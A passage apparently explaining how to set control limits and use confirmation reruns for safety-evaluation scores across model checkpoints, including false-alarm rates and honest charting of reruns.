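| 13 or more, twice | 0.38% | 66% | 6.2% |

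A team that keeps its old limit but acts only on confirmed alarms has moved from the first row to the second, and will miss most doublings at the first checkpoint. Steiner compensates by narrowing the limits. For normal noise, setting them at 1.8 standard deviations instead of 3 keeps the usual false-alarm rate of 0.27% when both samples must fall outside on the same side. Lowering the threshold from 17 to 14 has a similar effect here, and the two-run rule then gives fewer false alarms and better detection than the single-run rule. These figures assume that the noise in the two runs is independent, which would be false if the same unusually strict judge scored both.

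Steiner plots the original score and the confirmation score at the same point in time and joins them with a line. A safety chart should do the same, with a note of who investigated, what they reran and what they decided. Replacing the high score with the lower rerun would make the process look steadier than it is, and limits calculated from the edited record would be too narrow.

Several unconfirmed alarms can also be a sign that the limits are too narrow. If the false-alarm probability is 0.34% per checkpoint, three or more false alarms in 30 checkpoints would happen in about one in 7,000 such series, so a developer who sees that many has probably underestimated the noise. The developer should then measure the noise again, set new limits, and record the date and reason on the chart.
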